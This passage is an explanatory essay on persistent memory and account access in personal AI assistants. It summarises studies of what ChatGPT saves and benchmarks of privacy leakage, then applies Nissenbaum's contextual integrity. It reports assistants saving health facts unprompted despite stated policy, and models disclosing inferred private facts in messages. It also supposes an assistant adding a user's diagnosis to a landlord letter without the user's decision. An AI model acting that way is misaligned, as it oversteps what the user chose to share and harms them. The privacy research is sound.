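# Persistent Memory in Personal AI Assistants and the Ethics of Total Access

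## How a personal assistant remembers, and what it can reach

Personal AI assistants are programs that answer users' questions in ordinary language and increasingly carry out tasks for them. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is the most widely used. Each assistant runs on a large language model, which produces text but on its own carries nothing over between conversations. Since 2024, the companies that run assistants (their providers) have been adding persistent memory, which is information about a user that the assistant keeps after a conversation ends and uses in later ones. Many assistants can now also access the user's email, messages, calendar and bank accounts.

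A user's record is everything an assistant service holds about them: transcripts of conversations, notes, profiles, and copies of data from other accounts. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of its latest memory system, puts the scale at hundreds of millions of users and several years of conversation. Most users never look at where a fact goes after they type it or what the software can do with it there, but whether the record is safe, or fair to the other people who appear in it, depends a good deal on these mechanics.

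### One fact, step by step

Suppose a user, halfway through a conversation about sleeping badly, types: "I have started treatment for depression."

The service stores that message in a transcript, a log of the conversation that also holds details about each message. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT histories that 80 people had requested under the European Union's data protection law and then donated. Besides the text, the files recorded when each message was written and which model had answered.

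The assistant then chooses whether to write the fact down separately, usually without the user seeing. In the version of ChatGPT that Dash and colleagues studied, the language model could call a tool named "bio" to add, change or delete notes about the user. These notes, called saved memories, are short statements such as "User has started treatment for depression." The user can ask for one ("remember this"), or the model can write one unprompted. Nearly all were unprompted, as the researchers found an explicit request behind only 84 of 2,050 saved memories, about 4%. They detected requests by searching for words like "remember" and "store", so they would have missed requests worded differently, but it would take a great many of those to change the overall result.

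Most messages don't lead to a saved memory. Even in conversations where ChatGPT saved at least one memory, only about one in eleven of the 22,971 user messages led to one.

OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to store health information and other sensitive facts unless the user asks, so by that rule it shouldn't save the message about depression. Yet Dash and colleagues found health information in the saved memories of 35% of their participants, and so few memories were saved at a user's request that the rule can't have been working very well. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, now warns users that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it.

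Some services index their notes so that a later search can find the ones on a given topic. Others combine them into a profile, a running description of the user that software rewrites in the background. OpenAI calls its background process "dreaming". It works across many conversations, saves facts without being asked, and revises them as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went to Singapore in July 2026. The same process could turn "has started treatment" into "had treatment for depression in 2026", which would be more accurate than a stale note but would also be a medical history. A profile becomes an inferred profile when it contains a description that the user never gave in those words, such as "tends to withdraw when under pressure".

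Weeks later the user asks for help with planning a work trip. Nothing in this process has changed the language model itself. It answers from the text in its context window, which is the text the service gives it to read at that moment. An assistant remembers by giving the model old text again. According to the software company Kindo's product documentation, its system searches the stored memories and gives the relevant ones to the model as context. ChatGPT doesn't do this for every answer. OpenAI says it looks for personal context when that is likely to improve the response.

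If the search turns up the note about depression, the model may suggest a lighter schedule. If it doesn't explain why, the user can't tell that the travel advice is based on a medical fact.

Retrieval also makes more copies. If the answer mentions the treatment, it is now in a second transcript. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as location or diet, to write web search queries, so a stored fact can leave the conversation. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on.

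### What each design lets the user see

There are four main ways to build such a memory, and ChatGPT has used most of them. Its first memory was a list, which OpenAI announced in February 2024 and released that April. Fortune (2024) reported that it could hold a couple of thousand tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), or roughly 1,500 words. A user could read all of it in a few minutes and delete any line. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who led OpenAI's work on personalization, compared it to a notebook. One trap from the start was that deleting a chat did not erase the memories that came from it, as OpenAI pointed out in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*.

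The French company Mistral AI offers a stricter kind of list. According to its *What is the Memories feature?*, the assistant is designed to remember only what the user has explicitly stated, not what a message implies. This limits what the record can contain, but it would not keep out the sentence about depression, because that sentence is explicit.

In April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on past conversations as well as on the list. OpenAI did this with an early version of dreaming, so the line between searching old chats and summarising them was blurry from the beginning. ChatGPT has no separate storage limit on what it can reference from chat history, and the user has no short document to review. The user can open every old transcript but cannot tell which passages ChatGPT will draw on later. OpenAI added "memory sources" in May 2026 as a partial remedy. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT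 more personal* (2026) describes these as a control that shows some of the context behind a personalised answer, such as a saved memory or a past chat. OpenAI says that the sources may not show every factor that shaped a response.

In June 2026, the profile took over from the saved list. Dreaming had only supplemented the list until then, but OpenAI now considered it good enough to build the whole memory system on. The company had also cut the computing power needed to serve it to free users to about a fifth, which made it practical to offer to everybody. Users see a memory summary, a page of highlights that they can correct. OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, that are unsuitable for a summary, or that come from sources it doesn't display individually. So a user who finds no mention of depression on the page can't conclude that the system holds nothing about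 it. The "Don't mention this again" button makes future references less likely but doesn't delete the source.

Personal agents, which act for their users as well as answering them, use the fourth design. An agent's memory consists of ordinary files kept in its workspace. Optimizely's *Memory overview* describes the company's workplace agent, Opal, which keeps short, lasting details about the user in a file named FACTS.md and a running summary of recent activity in RECENTS.md. The user can open and edit its memory files. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent go further by letting people run them on their own hardware. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes such an agent's central file, often named soul.md, which sets out how the agent should behave and what it must not do without asking.

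Files are probably the easiest form of memory to read, at least for someone willing to open them, but the same fact can end up in several of them. A mention of depression could be in a notes file, an unfinished letter to an employer, and the output of a task from March, and the agent can read all three later.

The big consumer agents of autumn 2026 keep this workspace in the provider's cloud. Meta announced its agent, Muse, on 8 September. According to *Introducing Muse* (2026), each Muse runs on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on Meta's servers), which holds the agent, the user's data and the login credentials for any service the user connects. On 29 September, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT that each have their own cloud computer.

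By now one sentence about depression may exist in quite a few places:

| Copy of the fact | Where it lives | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | Chat history, on the provider's servers | The full text |
| A saved memory | A separate list, on the provider's servers | The full statement, in the settings |
| A line in a profile | The background summary, on the provider's servers | A page of highlights, with omissions |
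| A note in a workspace file | The agent's cloud computer, or the user's own machine | The file, if the product lets the user open it |
| A later answer that mentions it | Another transcript | The full text, for a user who thinks to look |
| An email from the clinic | The mail account, plus any chat that used it | The email, and sometimes a link to it under an answer |

### Connected accounts

The last row of the table matters because connected accounts can give the assistant facts the user never typed. A connected account is an email, message, calendar, bank or other account that the user lets the assistant read or operate.

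*AI Agents and Memory*, a policy brief from the US think tank New America, describes how an agent connects to outside services. A service publishes a list of operations that other software may request, such as creating a calendar event or searching a mailbox. The agent gets a temporary credential for the account, and a program the brief calls the orchestrator decides which operations to request and in what order. A shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, lets one agent connect to many services in the same way, much as one USB-C cable fits many devices.

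OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe how the company expanded what ChatGPT can reach between August and the end of October. OpenAI let users connect several Google accounts at once, Apple's iCloud mail and calendar, and Apple Messages on a Mac, where ChatGPT can read and search text conversations. It extended bank and investment connections to free users in the United States and added credit reports for subscribers there. It also let paying users give ChatGPT access to websites that require a login, such as an insurance portal.

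The user in treatment could therefore reveal their depression through a pharmacy charge, a reminder from the clinic, or an appointment every Tuesday at four. End-to-end encryption doesn't help much here. It protects messages in transit, but, as New America points out, an agent must read the decrypted text to summarise or act on a message.

### Reading, keeping, inferring, acting

An assistant's "access" to somebody's email covers four powers that a user could in principle grant or refuse separately: reading, storing, inferring and acting. An example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* uses all four. A dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. It must read something like a receipt, store the purchase record for some weeks, infer that the user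 would like the money back, and act by contacting the shop.

Reading is the power to open a source while doing a task. Permission screens handle it better than they handle the other powers. For example, Meta lets users choose whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it.

Keeping means retaining what was in a source, and an assistant can do this even after it can no longer read the source. OpenAI says that when a user disconnects an app, ChatGPT loses future access to it, but past conversations that used the app's content remain. An assistant can also read without keeping. Since August 2026, a ChatGPT user can start a temporary chat that draws on existing memories and connected apps but creates no new memories unless the user later saves the chat.

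Inferring means deriving something that nobody stated. New America imagines an agent that works out a user's health status from a calendar entry and passes it to an unrelated tool, or one that registers that the user spends more impulsively in overbooked weeks. Those cases are hypothetical, but inferring is routine. OpenAI's help page for its Atlas web browser included sample notes that ChatGPT could make from a person's browsing, such as that the user regularly visits two specialty tea sites. If the user had been visiting a forum about antidepressants instead, the same software would have produced a health record. Inferring is also the hardest of the four to refuse. Meta and OpenAI both let users disconnect a source or delete a conclusion, but neither lists a setting that lets the assistant read and keep information without drawing new conclusions from it. Mistral AI's rule about explicit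 statements comes closest.

Acting covers sending, buying, booking and cancelling. Providers put most of their visible safeguards on these actions. Meta's agent Muse, for instance, cannot see the user's passwords, because secure storage supplies them when Muse logs in. This does not limit what Muse can do once it is inside the account, so Meta adds a second program, the Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet and asks the user when permission is needed.

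An assistant has total access when it may read all of a user's accounts and history, keep what it learns indefinitely, draw whatever conclusions it can, and use any of it for any task. Getting the refund for the television also takes all four of these powers, but only over some shopping data, for a few weeks, and for one purpose. An assistant with total access could still have the receipt in ten years and bring it up in a conversation about the user's debts.

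### Where the defaults stand

None of the providers' agents described here starts with total access. Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and it shows a log of everything it has done and plans to do. Users can tell it to "forget" specific things and can opt out of having their interactions used to train Meta's models. Meta says it does not share conversations or the data on the virtual machine with its advertising systems. Later in 2026, it plans to offer a version that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta can technically access the current one.

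Some of ChatGPT's settings are cautious by default. It asks the user to approve both the text and the recipients before it sends anything through Apple Messages, and temporary chats ignore memory unless the user chooses otherwise. A user can also limit what memory is used for by confining it to a single project, so that conversations inside and outside the project cannot draw on each other. The restrictions are stricter for hospitals and clinics. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI keeps the new profile-building memory off by default and tells customers not to enter protected patient information while using it, because the contract that covers such data under US health privacy law does not extend to this feature. A clinic's receptionist therefore should not type the sentence about depression while using this feature, whereas a patient at home may, but is advised to review the settings or use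 a temporary chat.

Other defaults have loosened. For health data that users connect from 14 September 2026 onward, ChatGPT follows the user's general setting for connected apps, which starts at "Allow low-risk actions". This lets it use the data whenever relevant without asking each time, though it still asks before actions such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI justified the change by saying that more than 70% of people using the health feature had already chosen to allow this. These were people who had chosen to connect their health data, so they were presumably the users least worried about sharing it. The setting most of them chose deliberately is now the default for new users.

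The limits on how long an assistant keeps memories are looser than the limits on what it uses them for. Apart from temporary chats, none of the memory controls OpenAI lists lets a user set an expiry date for a remembered fact. Turning memory off does not delete old chats, and ChatGPT can build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. Even with memory off, OpenAI may make limited use of personal context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations.

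The agents are reaching more people. Muse began in the United States and is free for most purposes. MK counts Google's agent, Gemini Spark, among those that now read email and fill shopping carts. Dots were at first available to individuals only on plans that cost $100 a month or more. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month and brought them to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Depending on which accounts the user connects, a dot can browse, send email and make purchases without waiting for a prompt, although US subscribers can approve its purchases through a wallet in ChatGPT. Some users can already text their dot through an outside messaging company, and dots will soon have their own email addresses, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots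 AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. For large organisations on ChatGPT Enterprise, dots were off by default when they launched in September but have been on by default since 2 December.

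## What the stored record says about its user

Outsiders can't inspect a provider's servers, so most of what they know about real stored memories comes from users who downloaded their own data and gave it to researchers. Nearly all of this data comes from two groups of ChatGPT users. The first group is the 80 people, mostly from the United States and Europe, in the study by Dash and colleagues. The second is more than a thousand people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, whose files researchers at Rutgers University have analysed several times.

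### The saved memories of 65 people

Sixty-five of the 80 users had saved memories, with 2,050 entries in total, or about 32 each. ChatGPT had written 96% of these without a detected request from the user. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether each entry contained personal data as EU law defines it, or any of the kinds that the law specially protects, such as data about health, religion, political views or sexuality. They also used it to identify psychological content, meaning anything about what the user wants, intends, feels, believes or knows.

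| Content | Share of entries | Share of people with at least one such entry |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Specially protected data | 7% | 54% |
| Health data | about 4% | 35% |
| Psychological content | 52% | 97% |

The percentages of people must be based on the 65 who had memories, since 91% of all 80 would be 73, more than the 65. The figures in the columns differ widely because someone with 32 entries counts in the last column if even one is about health. The share of people is the better guide to privacy risk because one entry about an illness is enough to reveal it.

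Some rows are more reliable than others. Two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand. They agreed with each other on the legal categories 88% of the time, but the model agreed with them only 74% of the time on average. This disagreement is large relative to a category covering 7% of entries, so the 7%, and the health figures that depend on it, are rough. The 28% is probably too low, because EU law, read strictly, counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data, and every saved memory belongs to somebody's account.

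Agreement on psychological content was much higher, at 93%, but the category is broad. Almost three quarters of these entries record a "desire", which includes ordinary preferences and goals. Emotions appear in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries. Some entries are intimate. One recorded that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little immediate access to their doctors and not much money. EU law does not specially protect data about loneliness or money trouble.

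Most entries were accurate. Dash and colleagues describe 84% as directly grounded in what the user said, but that figure comes from matching words, and the text they matched against included ChatGPT's own earlier memories. The overlap fell to 47% when entries were compared with only the messages that triggered them. In a better test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9% came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. Others went slightly beyond what the user had said. For example, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana" after a user asked for bands like Nirvana.

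### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI first promised in February 2024 to steer ChatGPT away from saving health details unless asked. The company's help page still had a version of this promise when Dash and colleagues read it in January 2026. By October, OpenAI had replaced the promise on that page with the present warning, although another help page, *Your year with ChatGPT*, still carried it in September.

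About 88 of the donated entries concerned health, while people asked ChatGPT to remember something 84 times in total. Those requests could explain nearly all the health entries only if nearly all of them were about health.

Users might not be better off if ChatGPT kept the promise strictly. OpenAI's Christina Wadsworth Kaplan told Axios that a nurse once suggested four vaccinations for a trip, and ChatGPT added a fifth because of lab results Kaplan had uploaded earlier. The nurse agreed. OpenAI has since built products around this kind of help. According to OpenAI's *Health privacy policy*, conversations that use connected health accounts can create memories if memory is on.

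### Health in a larger sample

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) looked only at health information and compared what people typed with what ChatGPT saved. They used 179,057 conversations that 1,057 of the Rutgers donors had exported in February 2026. Llama 3.3, a model the researchers could run on their own computers, scored the user's side of each conversation from 1 to 5. A 1 meant no personal health information, a 4 meant the user had named a clinic or doctor, and a 5 meant a patient number or a stigmatised condition such as addiction or HIV. Two people checked 200 cases and agreed with the model's answer in 188.

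About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information, and 3.62% scored 4 or 5. The researchers then ran the same test on 7,051 memory entries from the 766 users who had any.

Their headline figure for memory, that 41% of entries disclose health information, is misleading because in 62% of those entries the "health information" was mainly the user's age, gender or job. The same model scored 82% of all entries as carrying no health risk, which under its instructions should mean that they held no personal health data. Entries whose main subject was a symptom or a stigmatised condition made up just under 4% of the total, close to the figure for health in the study by Dash and colleagues.

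Zaman and Hoque's totals don't support their further claim that ChatGPT disproportionately keeps high-risk medical details. In their data, 3.63% of memory entries scored 4 or 5, almost exactly the same share as for conversations. Symptoms made up 16% of the health conversations but only 4% of the health memories, so ChatGPT seems not to have saved most passing complaints.

They are more convincing on how a fact changes when ChatGPT saves it. A question about a cough becomes a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough", with no indication that it was one bad week. Another of their examples, with identifying details replaced, records that a user is in outpatient treatment for opioid addiction. They don't count how often a temporary problem becomes a lasting description, so their examples show only that it happens.

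A second count of the Rutgers data better shows what an ordinary memory list contains. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, extracted 12,112 separate memories from 766 users and had GPT-5 label them. (Zaman and Hoque's total is lower, probably because they grouped memories by conversation.) About 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. Garimella classed 84 memories (0.7%) from 46 users (6%) as "highly sensitive". These included 23 medical records, some with drug names and doses, a database username and password from a student's homework, and an access token for an analytics account. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass, done in a few hours, and warns that it may contain errors.

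All these counts cover only ChatGPT's older list of saved memories, not the profile it now builds in the background. Zaman and Hoque found that current exports don't seem to include any memory entries, so researchers may not be able to repeat these studies on the new system.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) instead questioned the assistants directly. In June and July 2026, it tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika by telling each one about two invented people, with details too unusual to guess, and then asking in various ways what it knew. The memory visible to users contained about 20% less than the assistants turned out to hold. This suggests that the donated lists understate what the services keep, though the test used only two invented people.

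### How harmless facts add up

Counting sensitive entries also misses aggregation, which is the combining of separate facts into a conclusion that none of them supports alone.

Suppose that over two months a user asks her assistant to move a meeting because she has to be at the pharmacy by 5:30, to check whether she can get a refund on a diving holiday, and then to plan a week of dinners with no raw fish, soft cheese or wine. She never says she is pregnant, and each request has plenty of other explanations, but anyone who saw all three would probably wonder if she was.

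Some invented numbers show how quickly the evidence builds. Say that 2% of users like her are pregnant at any time, which is odds of 1 to 49. Suppose the pharmacy trip is 1.5 times as likely if she is pregnant as if she isn't, the cancelled dive 4 times, and the change of diet 15 times. If the three clues are otherwise unrelated, their ratios multiply:

1/49 × 1.5 × 4 × 15 = 90/49

This is a probability of about 65%. The pharmacy trip alone would give 3%, the cancelled holiday 8%, and the diet 23%.

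If she got nervous and deleted the note about the pharmacy, which sounds the most medical, the probability that she is pregnant would only drop to 55%. Deleting the dinner request would lower it to 11%, but most people wouldn't think to delete a meal plan. Even with nothing deleted, there is roughly a one in three chance that she isn't pregnant, so an assistant that acted on the inference could be acting on a mistake.

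Models can draw inferences like this from real chat histories, and some of those inferences are wrong. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) took the histories of the same 1,057 donors, removed messages in which people described themselves, and asked Llama 3.3 to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. The F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds every case and makes no false guesses, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender.

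The errors followed stereotypes. The model treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It classed half of the women as men, placed about half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, and didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Users who fit the stereotypes lose some privacy, and the model may build an inaccurate profile of those who don't.

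### Whether assistants give the conclusion away

A model that can draw a conclusion won't necessarily reveal it. Two benchmarks from October 2026 test whether assistants reveal such conclusions while handling ordinary errands.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built MemJoin, a set of 288 invented histories. Each contains something sensitive about the user that a reader can learn only by combining several sessions. In one history, one session defines "Wickerway Circuit" as a repayment schedule for people behind on their rent, and other sessions connect the user's next payment to that schedule and give the date. The user later asks for a message telling the letting desk that the payment date has changed. The message doesn't need to mention arrears.

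The researchers fed the sessions to six systems that write and search an agent's memory. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, was told not to volunteer private facts and wrote the message from what each system retrieved. It wrote three versions per case, and the researchers counted a case as a disclosure if at least two versions stated the whole secret and tied it to the user.

This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. The rate was zero when the model had no history and 22.9% when it had the full text of every session. The memory systems probably did better than the full text partly because they lost or failed to retrieve some of the clues. With seven small models from three families, the rates ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%.

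We can infer little from these rates about the big consumer assistants. The models tested were far smaller, Qwen3.5-9B properly completed no more than about a fifth of the tasks, and other models rather than people graded the answers. In a more informative follow-up experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the names and reference codes that linked one memory to another, and examined 207 cases in which the service, place and date were all still visible. Disclosures fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another. The model still had access to the same sensitive details, but they were harder to link to the same person.

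*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests much stronger models and measures what the recipient of a message could work out about its sender. The researchers gave each model the memory of an invented user, with three records pointing to one private fact, such as diabetes, insomnia, a religion or financial distress. The model then answered a routine request, such as a travel coordinator's question about hotel needs. The researchers scored only tasks that the model could complete without using the private fact. A second model, playing the recipient, read the reply and guessed what was private about the sender.

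The table shows how often at least one of five replies named the fact, and how often the recipient's first guess was right for at least one of the five. The researchers subtracted the rate of correct guesses for replies written without the three records from the second figure. The "privacy prompt" was an instruction to the model not to overshare.

| Model | Named, ordinary prompt | Guessed, ordinary prompt | Named, privacy prompt | Guessed, privacy prompt |
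|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

With the privacy prompt, three of the models almost never named the fact, but the recipient could still guess it in 13% to 21% of cases. The models gave it away through considerate requests that nobody had told them to make, such as for low-sodium meals, blackout curtains or a seat near the restroom. Having GPT-6.1-Sol reason for longer made little difference to the guesses.

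Part of the gap between naming and guessing comes from how the researchers define naming. They search the reply for a short list of words, which for diabetes includes "diabetic" and "T1D" but not "insulin". In their worked example, GPT-6.1-Sol asks the hotel for a refrigerator to store insulin. They count this as a hint, though most people would say it tells the hotel that the user has diabetes.

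Of the 30 sensitive records in memory, 24 named the condition, so Huang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-6.1-Sol with those words removed. This barely changed the result under the privacy prompt, where the recipient's first guess was right in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% before.

### Why a list of sensitive topics falls short

EU law and OpenAI's promise both define sensitive data by topic. Such a rule is worth having because it could keep a list of someone's psychiatric drugs and doses out of memory, and it would recognise the sentence "I have started treatment for depression." But it would not stop a refund request for a diving holiday, because the topic of the request isn't sensitive.

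Adding enough topics to the list to protect the pregnant user would mean covering her meals, travel and errands, because almost anything can be a clue to something. Those are much of what she wants an assistant for. Yang and colleagues tried a crude version of this by masking or generalising personal details in memory. With one memory system, disclosures fell from 13.9% of cases to none, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 20.2% to 5.2%.

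Timing is also a problem, because when the assistant saves the note about the pharmacy, the other two requests don't exist yet and no check could find anything wrong with it. The check has to happen when the assistant combines several notes or is about to send something. Yang and colleagues had some success with a second model that was given each task's permissions and edited the answer before release, which cut disclosures to almost zero without reducing the overall completion rate. Huang and colleagues suggest that an assistant should ask whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medicine, and get the user's approval if a message could still reveal something.

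Checks on outgoing messages protect the user only from the recipients. The provider still has the three requests, and so does anyone else who can open the account.

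## Contextual integrity: privacy as appropriate flow

A list of sensitive topics covers what a fact is about but leaves out who is telling whom and on what terms, which is often what people care about. Somebody with depression probably wants their doctor to know about it but not their landlord, though the diagnosis is the same in both cases.

According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the social setting it came from, and lose it when somebody breaks those norms. How much other people know doesn't determine whether privacy has been lost.

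Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, developed the idea to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places and with everyday data-gathering, such as shop loyalty cards. Older theories had trouble with these cases because the information was never hidden. Anyone in a supermarket, for example, can see what is in a shopper's cart. But as Nissenbaum (2019) later put it in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, ten people who each see the cart on a different day are not equivalent to one company that records it every time.

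The 2004 version had two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution govern where the information may go afterwards. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) illustrates appropriateness with a patient talking to a doctor, where it is appropriate for the patient to discuss their physical condition but not their salary. In her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum developed a more detailed way to describe a flow.

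### The five parameters

A social context, in Nissenbaum's sense, is a structured setting such as medicine, school or friendship, with its own roles, activities, norms and purposes. (It has nothing to do with a language model's context window.) A complete norm about information in such a setting specifies five things, which she calls parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender, who passes it on
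- the recipient, who gets it
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a salary
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it may pass

The people involved always act in some role. A doctor who learns of an illness while treating the patient is in a different position from one who hears about it as the patient's neighbour.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five parameters. Examples include confidentiality, consent, notice, need, legal compulsion and sale. Nissenbaum uses a street camera to show why it should be a separate parameter. The camera captures much the same information as a passer-by would, but without reciprocity, because people can see a passer-by looking at them but can't see who is watching through the camera. They may therefore object to the camera even though any passer-by could see them.

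All five parameters matter, because a question that omits one is usually ambiguous. "Is it acceptable to share health data?" can't be answered without knowing whose data it is, who would get it and on what terms.

### From a broken norm to a verdict

To judge a new practice, an analyst describes the information flows it creates, specifies their parameters, and compares them with the established norms of the context. Nissenbaum calls any departure from those norms a prima facie violation, meaning it stands unless somebody can justify it. A priest who repeats a confession commits such a violation, and so would the US Census Bureau if it gave its raw data to immigration officials.

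The analyst then looks for a justification by asking who gains, who loses, and how the practice affects values such as fairness and autonomy. Much of this is familiar from any policy debate, but Nissenbaum also asks whether the practice serves the purposes of the context itself.

Suppose employers want to see applicants' medical records. If we considered only interests, we would weigh the employers' gain against the applicants' loss, and either could be greater. Nissenbaum adds that patients who fear such disclosures may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which endangers their health and sometimes other people's. This flow of information would therefore defeat the purpose of medicine. The same reasoning can justify overriding a patient's wishes. Doctors must report certain diseases to public health officials, and Nissenbaum accepts this breach of confidentiality because controlling disease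 is one of medicine's purposes.

### A diagnosis reaches the landlord

Suppose the user who has started treatment for depression asks their assistant to help write a letter asking the doctor about a lower dose, because the tablets are making them too tired to work. The assistant saves the diagnosis. A month later the user types, "Ask my landlord if I can pay the rent ten days late." The assistant sends a polite message explaining that the user's depression has kept them off work.

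| Parameter | Letter to the doctor | Message to the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user, as a patient | The user, as a tenant |
| Sender | The user, who supplied the diagnosis for this letter | The assistant, which added the diagnosis on its own and wrote in the user's name |
| Recipient | The doctor | The landlord |
| Type of information | A diagnosis | The same diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | No duty of confidence, and no decision by the user to disclose |

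Only the type of information is the same in the letter to the doctor and the message to the landlord, and it is the only parameter a list of sensitive topics covers. A filter that removed every mention of depression would correct the message to the landlord but would also remove information the doctor needs.

The verdict would change if the user had read the draft and decided to leave the sentence in. They would then be choosing to disclose their own diagnosis, and most people would consider that choice theirs to make. So an approval screen can help a good deal here, provided the user reads it.

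Without that approval, the message is a prima facie violation and hard to justify. Landlords expect to know something about a tenant's finances, and this one needs to know when the rent will arrive, but "I'm off sick and will be paid on the 12th" would have been enough. The diagnosis might win some sympathy, but it might also make the landlord reluctant to renew the lease, and the user had no chance to weigh that risk. A user who found out might also tell the assistant less the next time they needed help with a letter to the doctor.

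Some medical information can properly go to a landlord. If the user wanted permission to keep an assistance dog in a building that bans pets, the landlord would need some reason to make an exception. If the user agreed, a message that gave only that reason would probably be appropriate.

### One store for every task

Before AI assistants, keeping these facts apart took little effort. The doctor had the diagnosis, the landlord had the rent history, and neither could open the other's files. People mostly followed the norms of each setting, partly because breaking them took some trouble.

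An assistant with a single memory can draw on both sets of facts whenever it writes to anyone. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this problem. In it, one memory serves dozens of tasks, and the same fact may be necessary for one recipient and inappropriate for another.

A saved memory also loses most of the information that an assistant would need to apply the norm. "User has started treatment for depression" preserves the subject and the type of information, but not that the user mentioned the treatment for use in a letter to a doctor or expected confidentiality. The transcript may still show this, but a model that retrieves only the note would have to infer it. OpenAI's option to confine memory to one project restores some of the separation for users who organise their conversations into projects. But it would also prevent the assistant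 from using the diagnosis to suggest a lighter travel schedule, which the user might have welcomed.

The travel schedule shows a gap in the five parameters, because no new person learns anything when the assistant uses the diagnosis to plan a trip. The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who has worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of the theory, urged her to add a parameter for use, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. Something like this seems necessary for an assistant with total access, because the provider already has all the information and mainly its use varies from task to task.

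The theory works better for inference. Nissenbaum rejects companies' common assumption that if they properly hold some data about a person, they may also hold whatever they can infer from it. If the norm is that Facebook learns a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, Facebook departs from that norm when it infers the orientation from the user's friends. By the same reasoning, the pregnant user's assistant may properly know about her pharmacy trip, her diving refund and her dinners without being entitled to infer that she is pregnant. This doesn't make it easier to stop a model from drawing that conclusion, but it does mean that harmless inputs don't justify the inference.

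### Secrecy, control and a friend's secret

Nissenbaum's theory competes with two older accounts of privacy, both described in Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. Ruth Gavison defined privacy as a limit on other people's access to a person, including access through information. In its strictest form, this definition makes privacy a matter of secrecy. Charles Fried defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves".

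Nissenbaum thinks that equating privacy with secrecy makes privacy seem harder to keep than it is. If every disclosure reduces privacy, people must give some up whenever they see a doctor or apply for a mortgage. She argues that they lose no privacy in these cases because the information flows appropriately.

In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) objects that companies put control into practice by showing people a notice and asking them to agree, which assumes people can understand every relevant fact when they consent. This is especially hard for users of an assistant with a long memory, since what a fact reveals may depend on things they haven't typed yet. She still treats consent as one transmission principle among many.

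The three accounts lead to different conclusions in a harder case. A friend tells the user, in confidence, that she has started drinking again. The user is worried and freely tells the assistant the whole story, including the friend's name, to ask how to help.

If privacy is secrecy, the friend has lost some of it because a company now holds her secret, which seems right. But she also lost some when she told the user, and she would lose more if the user consulted a counsellor. Defining privacy as secrecy gives us no way to distinguish asking for advice from gossiping.

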